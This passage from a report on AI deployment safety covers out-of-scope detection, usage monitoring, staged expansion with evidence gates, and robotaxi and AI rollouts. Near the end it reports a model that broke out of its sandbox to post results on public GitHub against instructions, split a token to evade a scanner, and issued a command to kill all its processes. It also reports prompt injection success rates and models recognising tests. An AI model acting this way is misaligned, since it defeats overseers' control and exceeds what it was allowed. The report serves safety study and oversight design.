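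A licence still has some effect, because a large company with lawyers and a reputation will probably comply, and the developer can sue it if it doesn't. But the people least likely to comply are anonymous or hard to sue, and a misuse argument is mostly about them. An open-weight developer should therefore assume that every forbidden use will occur, and base its argument on what the model can't do even after someone has removed its safeguards.

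An integrator that builds a product on an open-weight model is in a much better position to enforce a boundary. It controls the computers the model runs on, so it can check accounts, run classifiers and place rules between the model and its tools. A hospital could enforce a narrow boundary around an open-weight model as firmly as around a closed one, but that boundary would not cover copies of the model outside the hospital's product.

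### Privacy, exclusion and concentrated power

Stronger enforcement usually means collecting more information. Companies store identity documents and conversations, and governments can demand them. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for other account data and provided some in seven cases. These numbers are small but can grow, and they exclude theft and accidental disclosure. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the result of an identity check and deleting the document. It can also prefer technical limits where they work. For example, an assistant without a payment tool can't make fraudulent payments, whoever is using it.

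Vetting also shuts out people with good reasons for access. A hospital in Nairobi faces attackers too, but its security team couldn't get Mythos 5.1 at release because the hospital isn't a US organisation. Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Defenders of restricted access can argue that releasing a dangerous capability is hard to reverse, while a company can admit more customers later. That justifies a small initial release, but the company still needs a reason to keep access restricted. Until access widens, it could run the model for excluded hospitals, for example by scanning their systems with their permission.

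The hardest objection is that a few companies decide who may use very capable models and for what, and they can make exceptions. Anthropic's usage policy lets it tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Governments can also press for exceptions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

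Some people will see that dispute as a company overruling an elected government, and others as a useful check on state power. The case shows that a customer far more powerful than the company can press it to waive a usage restriction. A safety argument that relies on such a restriction should identify who can waive it and require a new safety review before anyone does. Publishing the criteria for access and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would answer part of the objection that it is overruling a government, because outsiders could then see whether it was applying its own rules. Giving the public a say in those rules would still take legislation.

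## Detecting use outside the assessed conditions

The office assistant's owner needs to detect individual requests outside the scope statement, such as a question about a drug dose. The owner also needs to detect changes in the mix of requests, which can make a safety figure wrong even if every request is permitted.

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in 0.1% of email drafts and 2% of spreadsheet analyses. If nine-tenths of requests are for emails, the overall error rate is 0.29%. If spreadsheets grow from a tenth of requests to four-tenths, it rises to 0.86%, although the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. With x for a request and y for whether the answer is wrong:

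P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same

Under covariate shift, the owner can calculate the new error rate from the new shares without more tests. But if people also start to bring harder spreadsheets than the testers used, the 2% no longer applies, and the owner needs new tests to measure the error rate.

### Unfamiliar requests and unsafe ones

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that differ from a reference collection, usually the model's training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarisation model that receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is unfamiliar and out of scope, but harmless. A plain-English question about a drug dose could be both out of scope and harmful, but a general-purpose model has probably seen thousands like it, so a detector of unfamiliar text would let it through. The same detector might stop a permitted email full of regional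 slang.

A general-purpose model's training data cover too much to be a good boundary for detecting out-of-scope use. The owner can instead compare new requests with a collection of in-scope ones. Even then, as Ryan and McDermid objected, the domain a model has learned may not match the written one, so the model can still fail on a familiar, permitted request.

### Detectors for single requests

Detectors for language models use several kinds of signal:

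- A scope classifier learns from examples of permitted and excluded requests. It can miss excluded requests that don't resemble its examples.
- A distance detector turns each request into a list of numbers, its representation, and measures how far this lies from those of known in-scope requests.
- A likelihood detector measures how probable a language model finds the text. Typing errors make a permitted request improbable, while a fluent question about a dose is highly probable.
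- An uncertainty detector checks how confident the model is, or how much its answers vary when it repeats the task. Repetition is slow, and a model can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar input, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns.

A common distance measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the representation of a new request, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the in-scope ones, it is:

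√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The covariance adjusts the distance for ordinary variation among in-scope requests. If these requests vary widely in length but little in subject, an unusual length adds little to the distance, while an unusual subject adds a lot.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested such detectors as gates that reject or reroute a request before the model writes an answer. The detectors used internal representations from small open models. The researchers set the threshold at a score that only a small share of in-scope requests held out from the detector's training exceeded. With a 5% target and 999 held-out requests, the gate should wrongly reject at most 5.1% of future in-scope requests. This guarantee requires future requests to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so covariate shift can break it.

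The table gives the average share of requests that two of the detectors rejected. The classifier is a linear model trained on in-scope requests and a sample of out-of-scope ones.

| Requests | Should the gate reject them? | Classifier | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation texts sent to a service that rates film reviews | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence pairs from a reasoning test sent to a service that sorts newsgroup posts | Yes | 40% | 0% |
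| Banking questions sent to a travel assistant | Yes | 94% | 92% |
| Bank customers' questions outside the supported list | Yes | 4% | 18% |
| Rewordings of supported bank questions | No | 13% | 100% |
| Ordinary in-scope requests | No | 6% | 5% |

Both detectors worked well when the subject was clearly different. When tested on the bank's own boundary between supported and unsupported questions, the distance detector rejected every reworded version of a supported question but accepted 82% of the unsupported questions. It measured how unfamiliar the wording was, but the bank needs to know whether a question is supported.

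In the newsgroup row, the distance detector failed in a different way. It tended to give out-of-scope requests higher scores than in-scope ones, but never high enough to cross the threshold. A good ranking score in a research paper therefore doesn't show that a detector used as a gate will block any out-of-scope requests.

In a separate comparison on one model, Li and colleagues report a much better result for the classifier on bank questions. At a setting that caught 95% of unsupported questions, it wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 4% in the table, so an integrator should test a detector on its own boundary before relying on either figure. An integrator that rents a closed model also can't read the model's internal representations, so it would need to run a separate open model as the detector.

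Researchers also use these scores to predict errors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to find false statements in a model's reasoning. This can help catch bad answers to permitted requests, but it doesn't show whether a request is in scope.

### How a vehicle's monitor compares

A vehicle's monitor checks named attributes, such as speed and road type, against written limits. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic said that a carmaker knows how fast its car can go, but an AI developer doesn't know everything its system can do.

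Vehicles have a similar difficulty with attributes that need interpretation. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that accept images could recognise 232 driving conditions, including road markings, signs and weather, in 2,320 photographs. GPT-4o identified the labelled condition in 40% of the photographs with a simple prompt and in 73% with detailed instructions for each type of condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the detailed instructions.

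Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a monitor in a moving car, because a missed condition could let the automation run where it is unsafe. They think it is good enough for checking routes in advance, where a person can correct mistakes. False alarms matter too, since an unnecessary emergency stop in dense traffic is dangerous.

An assistant's owner can read some attributes directly, such as the account and the connected tools, and can usually detect language easily except in very short or mixed messages. Purpose is the hardest attribute to detect, so it causes most of the errors below.

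### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are out of scope. A detector flags 90% of the out-of-scope conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| In scope | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. With q for the out-of-scope share, s for sensitivity and a for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

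Share of flags that are correct = s × q / (s × q + a × (1 − q))

The share of the detector's flags that are correct depends on q, the fraction of conversations that are out of scope. Half would be correct if q were about 1.1%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, but two language models reading the same words rarely make independent mistakes.

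### Estimating the out-of-scope share

The flag rate, f, contains both correct and false flags, so it can't be used directly as the out-of-scope share. In the example it is 1.089%, almost 11 times the true share. The owner can correct for this by solving f = s × q + a × (1 − q) for q:

q = (f − a) / (s − a)

With the right values, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

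| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated out-of-scope share |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 0.11%. The owner would have to check about 3.8 million in-scope conversations to know the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

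Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations is easier. If they read 1,000 and find that 83 are out of scope, the detector caught between about 710 and 1,090 out-of-scope conversations in the million, with 95% confidence. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives an out-of-scope share of 0.08% to 0.12%, without using the false-positive rate.

This estimate now depends entirely on the detector's sensitivity. If the detector catches 45% of out-of-scope conversations instead of the assumed 90%, the true share is twice the estimate. The missed conversations are hard to find because only about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations in the example is out of scope. The office assistant's monthly review of 10,000 random conversations would find about ten out-of-scope conversations, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The owner needs both methods because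 the random review is less precise than reading 1,000 flagged conversations but can reveal kinds of use that the detector never catches.

### Comparing test and live conversations

A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ by at least as much as the observed ones. Suppose 10% of 2,000 test conversations are in Spanish, compared with 12% of 2,000 live ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so the mix has probably changed. With a million conversations in each sample, even a rise from 10% to 10.1% would be statistically significant. A large company will therefore find significant differences every week, so it should set its limits by how much a change affects the harm rate.

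Checking one attribute at a time can miss changes in combinations, such as more medical questions in Spanish but fewer in English. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell test conversations from live ones, then try it on conversations it hasn't seen. If the two sources are alike, it will be right about half the time. With 2,000 new conversations, half from each source, accuracy above about 52% is evidence of a difference. Someone then has to find out what the classifier is using, because the difference may be harmless, such as testers' better spelling.

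Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a version of this comparison without training a new classifier. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The format of the tests, such as exam-style questions, often revealed that they were tests.

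If a model can recognise a test, it may behave differently in one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial check that compares how often, in evaluations and in live traffic, a model states that it is being tested. A high rate in evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The owner can also test for changes continuously. Li and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls slightly with each acceptance. Suppose the office assistant's detector normally flags at most 1.1% of conversations, and the owner wants to know if out-of-scope use has risen from 0.1% to 1%, which would raise the flag rate to 1.89%:

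- each flag multiplies the score by 1.89 / 1.1, or about 1.72
- each unflagged conversation multiplies it by 98.11 / 98.9, or about 0.992

If the flag rate is still at or below 1.1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the owner checks it. If out-of-scope use has risen to 1%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 1,300 conversations, which takes about an hour at a million conversations a month. A monthly review could take weeks to reveal the change. But the alarm shows only that flags have become more common. A new feature that causes false flags would also set it off, so someone still has to read the flagged conversations. Li and colleagues tested the method on shuffled, stored data, which is more regular than live traffic.

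### What usage studies can show

Topics, languages and user groups can change quickly. By mid-2025, over 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A safety team that still weighted its results by the older mix would have given work 47% of the weight instead of less than 30%. Education grew from about 9% of Claude use at the start of 2025 to more than 12% by August, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

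*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated, privacy-preserving classification to study a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of them. Chatterji and colleagues also found that the gap between men's and women's use had narrowed greatly and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Both changes could make old test results less representative of current use, even if the topics stayed the same.

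Anthropic's tool, Clio, doesn't need a list of topics in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and records attributes such as its language.
2. The software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A language model gives each group a title and description, and the software discards groups with too few users or conversations.
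4. Another check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. An analyst explores the remaining groups on a map, which can show how fast each is growing.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected risks.

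Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that a detector checking one request at a time can't detect. In one case, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts.

Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and had often missed sexual content in translation requests. The office assistant's owner should expect similar errors, because an employee improving their own CV and a manager ranking ten CVs use much the same words.

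Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a kind of use is absent and isn't suited to finding rare cases. A dangerous use that occurs five times in a million conversations may never form a group large enough to appear. Clio is therefore better for finding uses missing from a scope statement than for showing that an exclusion works.

Anthropic (2026) has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. A team at Stanford University found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. A company that had tested its assistant mainly on casual questions would have to reconsider its evidence after such a finding.

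The outside groups developed their questions for the tool on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with more casual and creative use than the Claude conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat sorted Claude conversations into misleading categories. These errors were hard to catch because the researchers couldn't read the original conversations.

That restriction is meant to protect users, but in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that Clio's informal safeguards are enough to keep sensitive information private.

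### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also reduce the difference between tests and use by building the tests from recent traffic. Williams and colleagues took random points in ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after the user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to live traffic to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

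When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual set. But for GPT-5.4, the method did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It was most useful where behaviour had changed, and the developer doesn't know in advance where that will be.

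Williams and colleagues made their largest forecasting error on a behaviour in which GPT-5.4 uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that without those differences this forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

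Some rates also varied widely while the same model was in use. The rate of the typical behaviour changed more between weeks within one release than between successive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A single measurement at launch can therefore become inaccurate before anyone replaces the model.

Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Both sources can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also can't contain uses that a new feature will make possible.

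### Use that nobody can see

Usage studies leave out a lot of use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, API use, Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The published Clio results exclude business customers. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

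A developer may therefore know least about integrators' products, which often give a model new tools and new kinds of user. With open-weight models, it cannot see any use on other people's computers. The use a developer cannot see may also differ from the rest, since people could prefer temporary chats for the subjects a scope statement excludes.

If the developer sees a fraction v of all use and finds an out-of-scope share q there, the overall share lies between:

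v × q and v × q + (1 − v)

Suppose a developer sees 60% of use and finds that 0.1% of what it sees is out of scope. The out-of-scope share of all use could be anywhere from 0.06% to 40.06%. If out-of-scope use is ten times as common in the hidden part, the overall share is 0.46%. The developer has to state and justify an assumption like this in the safety argument. An integrator could provide evidence for it by running its own detector and sending the developer only monthly counts, the number of conversations checked, and the detector's measured error rates.

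### When to act, and how

A car that detects it is outside its operational design domain can block the automation from starting or begin a safe fallback, and its operator can remove a road from the network. An AI assistant has similar options.

| Response | When it fits | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | One request is clearly outside the scope and a wrong answer could hurt someone | The assistant won't set a drug dose and suggests asking a pharmacist | The user rewords the question, or has nobody else to ask |
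| Hand over to a person | The request is urgent or hard to classify | A trained employee takes over when a user mentions suicide | Nobody is available |
| Restrict a feature | The danger depends on one tool or type of input | The company turns off file uploads for an account that keeps sending batches of CVs | Honest users of that account lose the feature |
| Withdraw the claim | The evidence no longer describes the actual use | The company stops citing its old harm rate and tells customers why | The use continues unless the company also limits it |

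The response should depend on how reliable the flag is. In the base-rate example, there are 11 false flags for every correct one, so declining every flagged request makes sense only if answering an out-of-scope request does more than 11 times as much harm as refusing a proper one. That is plausible for drug doses but not for homework. When a flag is doubtful, the assistant can ask what the user is trying to do, which takes an honest user a few seconds to answer. But an attacker can lie, so asking won't protect against deliberate misuse.

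Handing over flagged requests requires enough staff to handle them. At five minutes each, 10,890 flags a month would take about 900 hours, or the full-time work of six people. If the company has only two people for this work, it must either accept long waits or raise the detector's threshold and miss more out-of-scope requests. It should state its choice and the resulting sensitivity in the safety argument.

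Stopping isn't always safe either. If an agent detects a problem after cancelling a customer's flight and stops before booking the new one, the customer is left without a ticket. Its fallback should finish or reverse the step, or give a person what they need to do so. Someone in crisis may be worse off if the conversation just ends. Engineers need to test these fallbacks with out-of-scope conversations, including ones that go out of scope halfway through.

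For changes in the mix, the owner should fix the thresholds before looking at the data. For the office assistant's 0.3% limit on excluded purposes, which is 30 conversations in the monthly sample, the rules could be:

| Excluded purposes found | What the owner can conclude | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | The share is below the limit, with 95% confidence | Continue |
| 21 to 39 | The sample can't settle it | Review another 20,000 conversations within a week |
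| 40 or more | The share is above the limit, with 95% confidence | Restrict the purpose responsible and withdraw the claim until new evidence supports it |

Some findings should lead to action however rare they are. One conversation in which the assistant set a dangerous dose is a reason to check the medical exclusion immediately, even if the other 9,999 conversations were fine.

Withdrawing a claim affects everyone who relied on it. If the software company that makes the hospital tool learns that a fifth of the notes are now in Polish, the hospitals need to know which summaries the company's evidence still covers. The company could keep its claim for English notes, stop summarising Polish ones, and ask the hospitals to recheck summaries of Polish notes already in patients' records.

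## Widening the permitted uses step by step

The office assistant can draft emails but can't send them. Its owner may want to let it send them, which would widen the deployment envelope (the set of users, uses and connections permitted at a given time). The old safety argument doesn't cover sending, and the best evidence about it would come from real sent emails, which the owner can't collect until it permits some sending. The owner can deal with this by widening the envelope in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence meets a condition fixed in advance, called an evidence gate.

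### A plan for one change

1. Change one attribute at a time. If the owner adds sending and Portuguese in the same week and errors rise, it won't know which change caused them.
2. State which old evidence carries over, and why.
3. Fix the gate before seeing any results.
4. Cap the number of people and actions in the new stage.
5. Write a stopping rule that names what would end the stage early and who decides.
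6. Keep a way back to the previous envelope, and test it.

For the office assistant, the plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry for sending email |
|---|---|
| Change | The assistant may send email to the user's colleagues. Everything else stays the same. |
| Old evidence that carries over | Tests of refusals and languages, after a short retest with the new system prompt |
| Old evidence that doesn't | Anything that relies on an employee reading an answer before it has an effect |
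| Gate | No confidential file reaches the wrong person in 60,000 emails, and instructions planted by testers succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts |
| Cap | 200 employees, each sending up to 15 emails a day for 20 working days |
| Stopping rule | One leaked file ends the stage. The head of safety decides, without needing the sales team's agreement. |
| Way back | One switch returns the assistant to drafts only |

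As with languages and input types, separate evidence for each change doesn't cover the combination. The owner has to test Portuguese emails sent without review before permitting them.

Setting the gate early also means setting the number of attempts. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If the team tests five successive versions without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The safety argument should therefore include the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

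### How much old evidence carries over

After a change, companies often either reuse all their old evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a value for the old evidence between these extremes. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete description of what the assessor believed before the tests, while the conservative version needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend. It then gives the result for the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits those statements.

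Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, which is about as much as 120 summer scenarios would add. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

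The numbers are illustrative, but even in this favourable case, most of the old evidence no longer counts. Companies usually widen towards harder conditions, so they can't assume that the new ones are no worse. The office assistant's old conversations contain no sent emails.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the car's software fixed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. A company that replaces its model and widens the permitted uses at the same time may have to start collecting data again.

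The records also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log that only counts failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The office assistant's log should distinguish an email sent to the wrong person from one the assistant wrongly refused to send.

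### What a clean pilot can't show

Suppose the pilot sends 60,000 emails without a leak. By the rule of three, the leak rate is probably below 3 in 60,000, or one in 20,000. The owner now wants to admit 2,000 employees, who will send 600,000 emails in the next 20 working days. If the leak rate is one in 20,000, the owner should expect 30 leaks in that time.

A longer pilot wouldn't change this figure if the next stage were still ten times larger. With n for the number of sessions (here, emails) in the pilot:

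10n × 3/n = 30

If the next stage is ten times the size of the pilot, a pilot with no leaks leaves up to 30 expected leaks plausible in that stage, whatever the pilot's size. A clean pilot of 6 million emails would support a much lower leak rate than a smaller one, but the next stage would contain 60 million emails. The figure of 30 is an upper limit, and the true number of leaks could be zero.

Keeping that number at one would limit the next stage to a third of all the use so far. Growing from 1,000 sessions to 1 million would then take about 24 stages, compared with three if each stage were ten times as large as everything before it. Few companies would accept 24 stages, so most need something besides a clean record.

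A stopping rule does nothing unless someone is looking for leaks, and it helps most when they notice one quickly. At one leak per 20,000 emails, the larger stage would produce 1.5 leaks per working day. If the owner needs two days to notice the first leak and turn off sending, the company should expect about four leaks instead of 30.

A severity limit reduces the damage from each failure. The office assistant can write only to colleagues, so a leaked file stays inside the company. Such a leak may be tolerable for a sales forecast but not for a colleague's medical record, so the owner could block files like medical records from email.

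The owner can also use evidence from before the pilot. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a method for doing this with self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, the method ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Safe operation then improves the estimate for the next period.

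A simplified calculation shows why the starting confidence matters. Let θ be the owner's confidence, before the pilot, that the assistant can't leak a file at all. If it can, let x be the chance that the pilot would have been clean anyway. If the next stage is k times as large as the pilot, then after a clean pilot:

Chance of at least one leak = (1 − θ)(x − xᵏ⁺¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Nobody knows x. If leaks were common, the pilot would probably have revealed them, and if they were extremely rare, the next stage would probably have none either. The table uses the most dangerous value, which is between these extremes.

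| Confidence before the pilot | Next stage the same size | Next stage ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| 50% | At most 17% | At most 40% |
| 90% | At most 2.6% | At most 7.3% |
| 99% | At most 0.25% | At most 0.72% |

These limits depend on how fast the company expands and what it knew beforehand, not on the size of the pilot. The owner could add a check that lets the assistant attach a file only if the recipient already has permission to open it. If the check has no flaws, the assistant can't leak a file. Raising confidence in the check from 90% to 99% would cut the risk of a tenfold expansion to a tenth, so the owner may learn more by spending the next month trying to break the check than by having the assistant send more emails without a leak.

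### Waymo's freeways and flooded roads

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, decides whether to expand its operational design domain or launch new software. Waymo sets performance criteria before each step and delays the step if it hasn't established readiness. Some criteria are specific. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo runs the candidate software through simulated scenarios for the new domain and compares collisions and serious injuries with acceptance criteria. But the final standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo's own experts judge from all the evidence.

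Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs in 15 metropolitan areas. It added freeways in November 2025. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that only selected riders had freeway access at first, which limited exposure. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director explained that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can differ there. Waymo therefore knew about both of these conditions before they caused trouble.

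| Date | What happened on freeways |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway trips to selected riders |
| May 2026 | It pauses them after cars enter construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 vehicles |
| July 2026 | It resumes freeway trips |
| 1 October to 9 November 2026 | Its cars are involved in 11 closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November 2026 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stops freeway trips everywhere |
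| Late November 2026 | It recalls 4,488 vehicles, with staying off freeways as the interim remedy |

The 11 incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A gate based only on injuries would have let the service continue. The DMV acted on the incursions, which is more sensible because incursions are common enough to count before a car hits a construction worker.

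The DMV also said that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A fix can fail like any other change, so it needs its own gate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator is examining whether another Waymo fix, a 2025 update, stopped the cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the reported incidents came after it.

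This time the DMV will decide whether Waymo may return to California's freeways. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but CBS News doesn't mention a failure rate that Waymo has to meet.

Flooding caused a similar problem. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane. The software recognised the water and slowed down but didn't stop, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, so the car had apparently been inside the old limits. A monitor that only checked for domain exits would not have raised an alarm. Waymo could narrow the limits quickly because it owns the whole fleet. It applied the new restrictions the same day, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags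 major safety issue* reports.

Waymo's published safety figures can't show whether its cars are safe in a new condition. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. These are averages over all its driverless miles, and driving near closed freeway lanes probably makes up a tiny share of those miles. Performance there could get much worse without visibly changing the average.

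The total number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the crash rate per million miles is falling. People on the street are affected by the total, so a plan for widening the permitted uses should forecast both the total and the rate.

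The best-known expansion to fail was that of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, its fallback manoeuvre, and injured her by dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. An outside body can properly judge whether an expansion should go ahead only if the company shows it all the evidence.

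### Staged releases of AI models

OpenAI released four successively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, between February and November 2019 because it worried that people would use the largest to produce misleading text. It watched for misuse between releases and reported no strong evidence of any. Releasing the model in stages limited early exposure, but OpenAI couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded. Monitoring the small model for misuse also gave only weak evidence about whether people would misuse the largest, which had about 12 times as many parameters.

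Anthropic set a much clearer cap on its browser agent, limiting the August 2025 trial to 1,000 subscribers. They used an extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms in their browsers. Anthropic had tested the agent on 123 prompt injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some high-risk sites, such as those for financial services.

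At an 11.2% success rate, one such attack on each pilot user would have produced about 112 successes, compared with 112,000 for a million users. The limit on users and the blocked sites therefore provided much of the protection that the other safeguards couldn't yet provide.

OpenAI tested a model built to work alone for very long periods with a small internal group. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's usual tests had missed some of the model's behaviour. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on public GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required. In another task, it split an access token in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it.

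OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

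One of the misses rated low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A gate should rate such an action by the damage it could have done, since the next one may not time out. The pause also couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already copied the method into their own entries.

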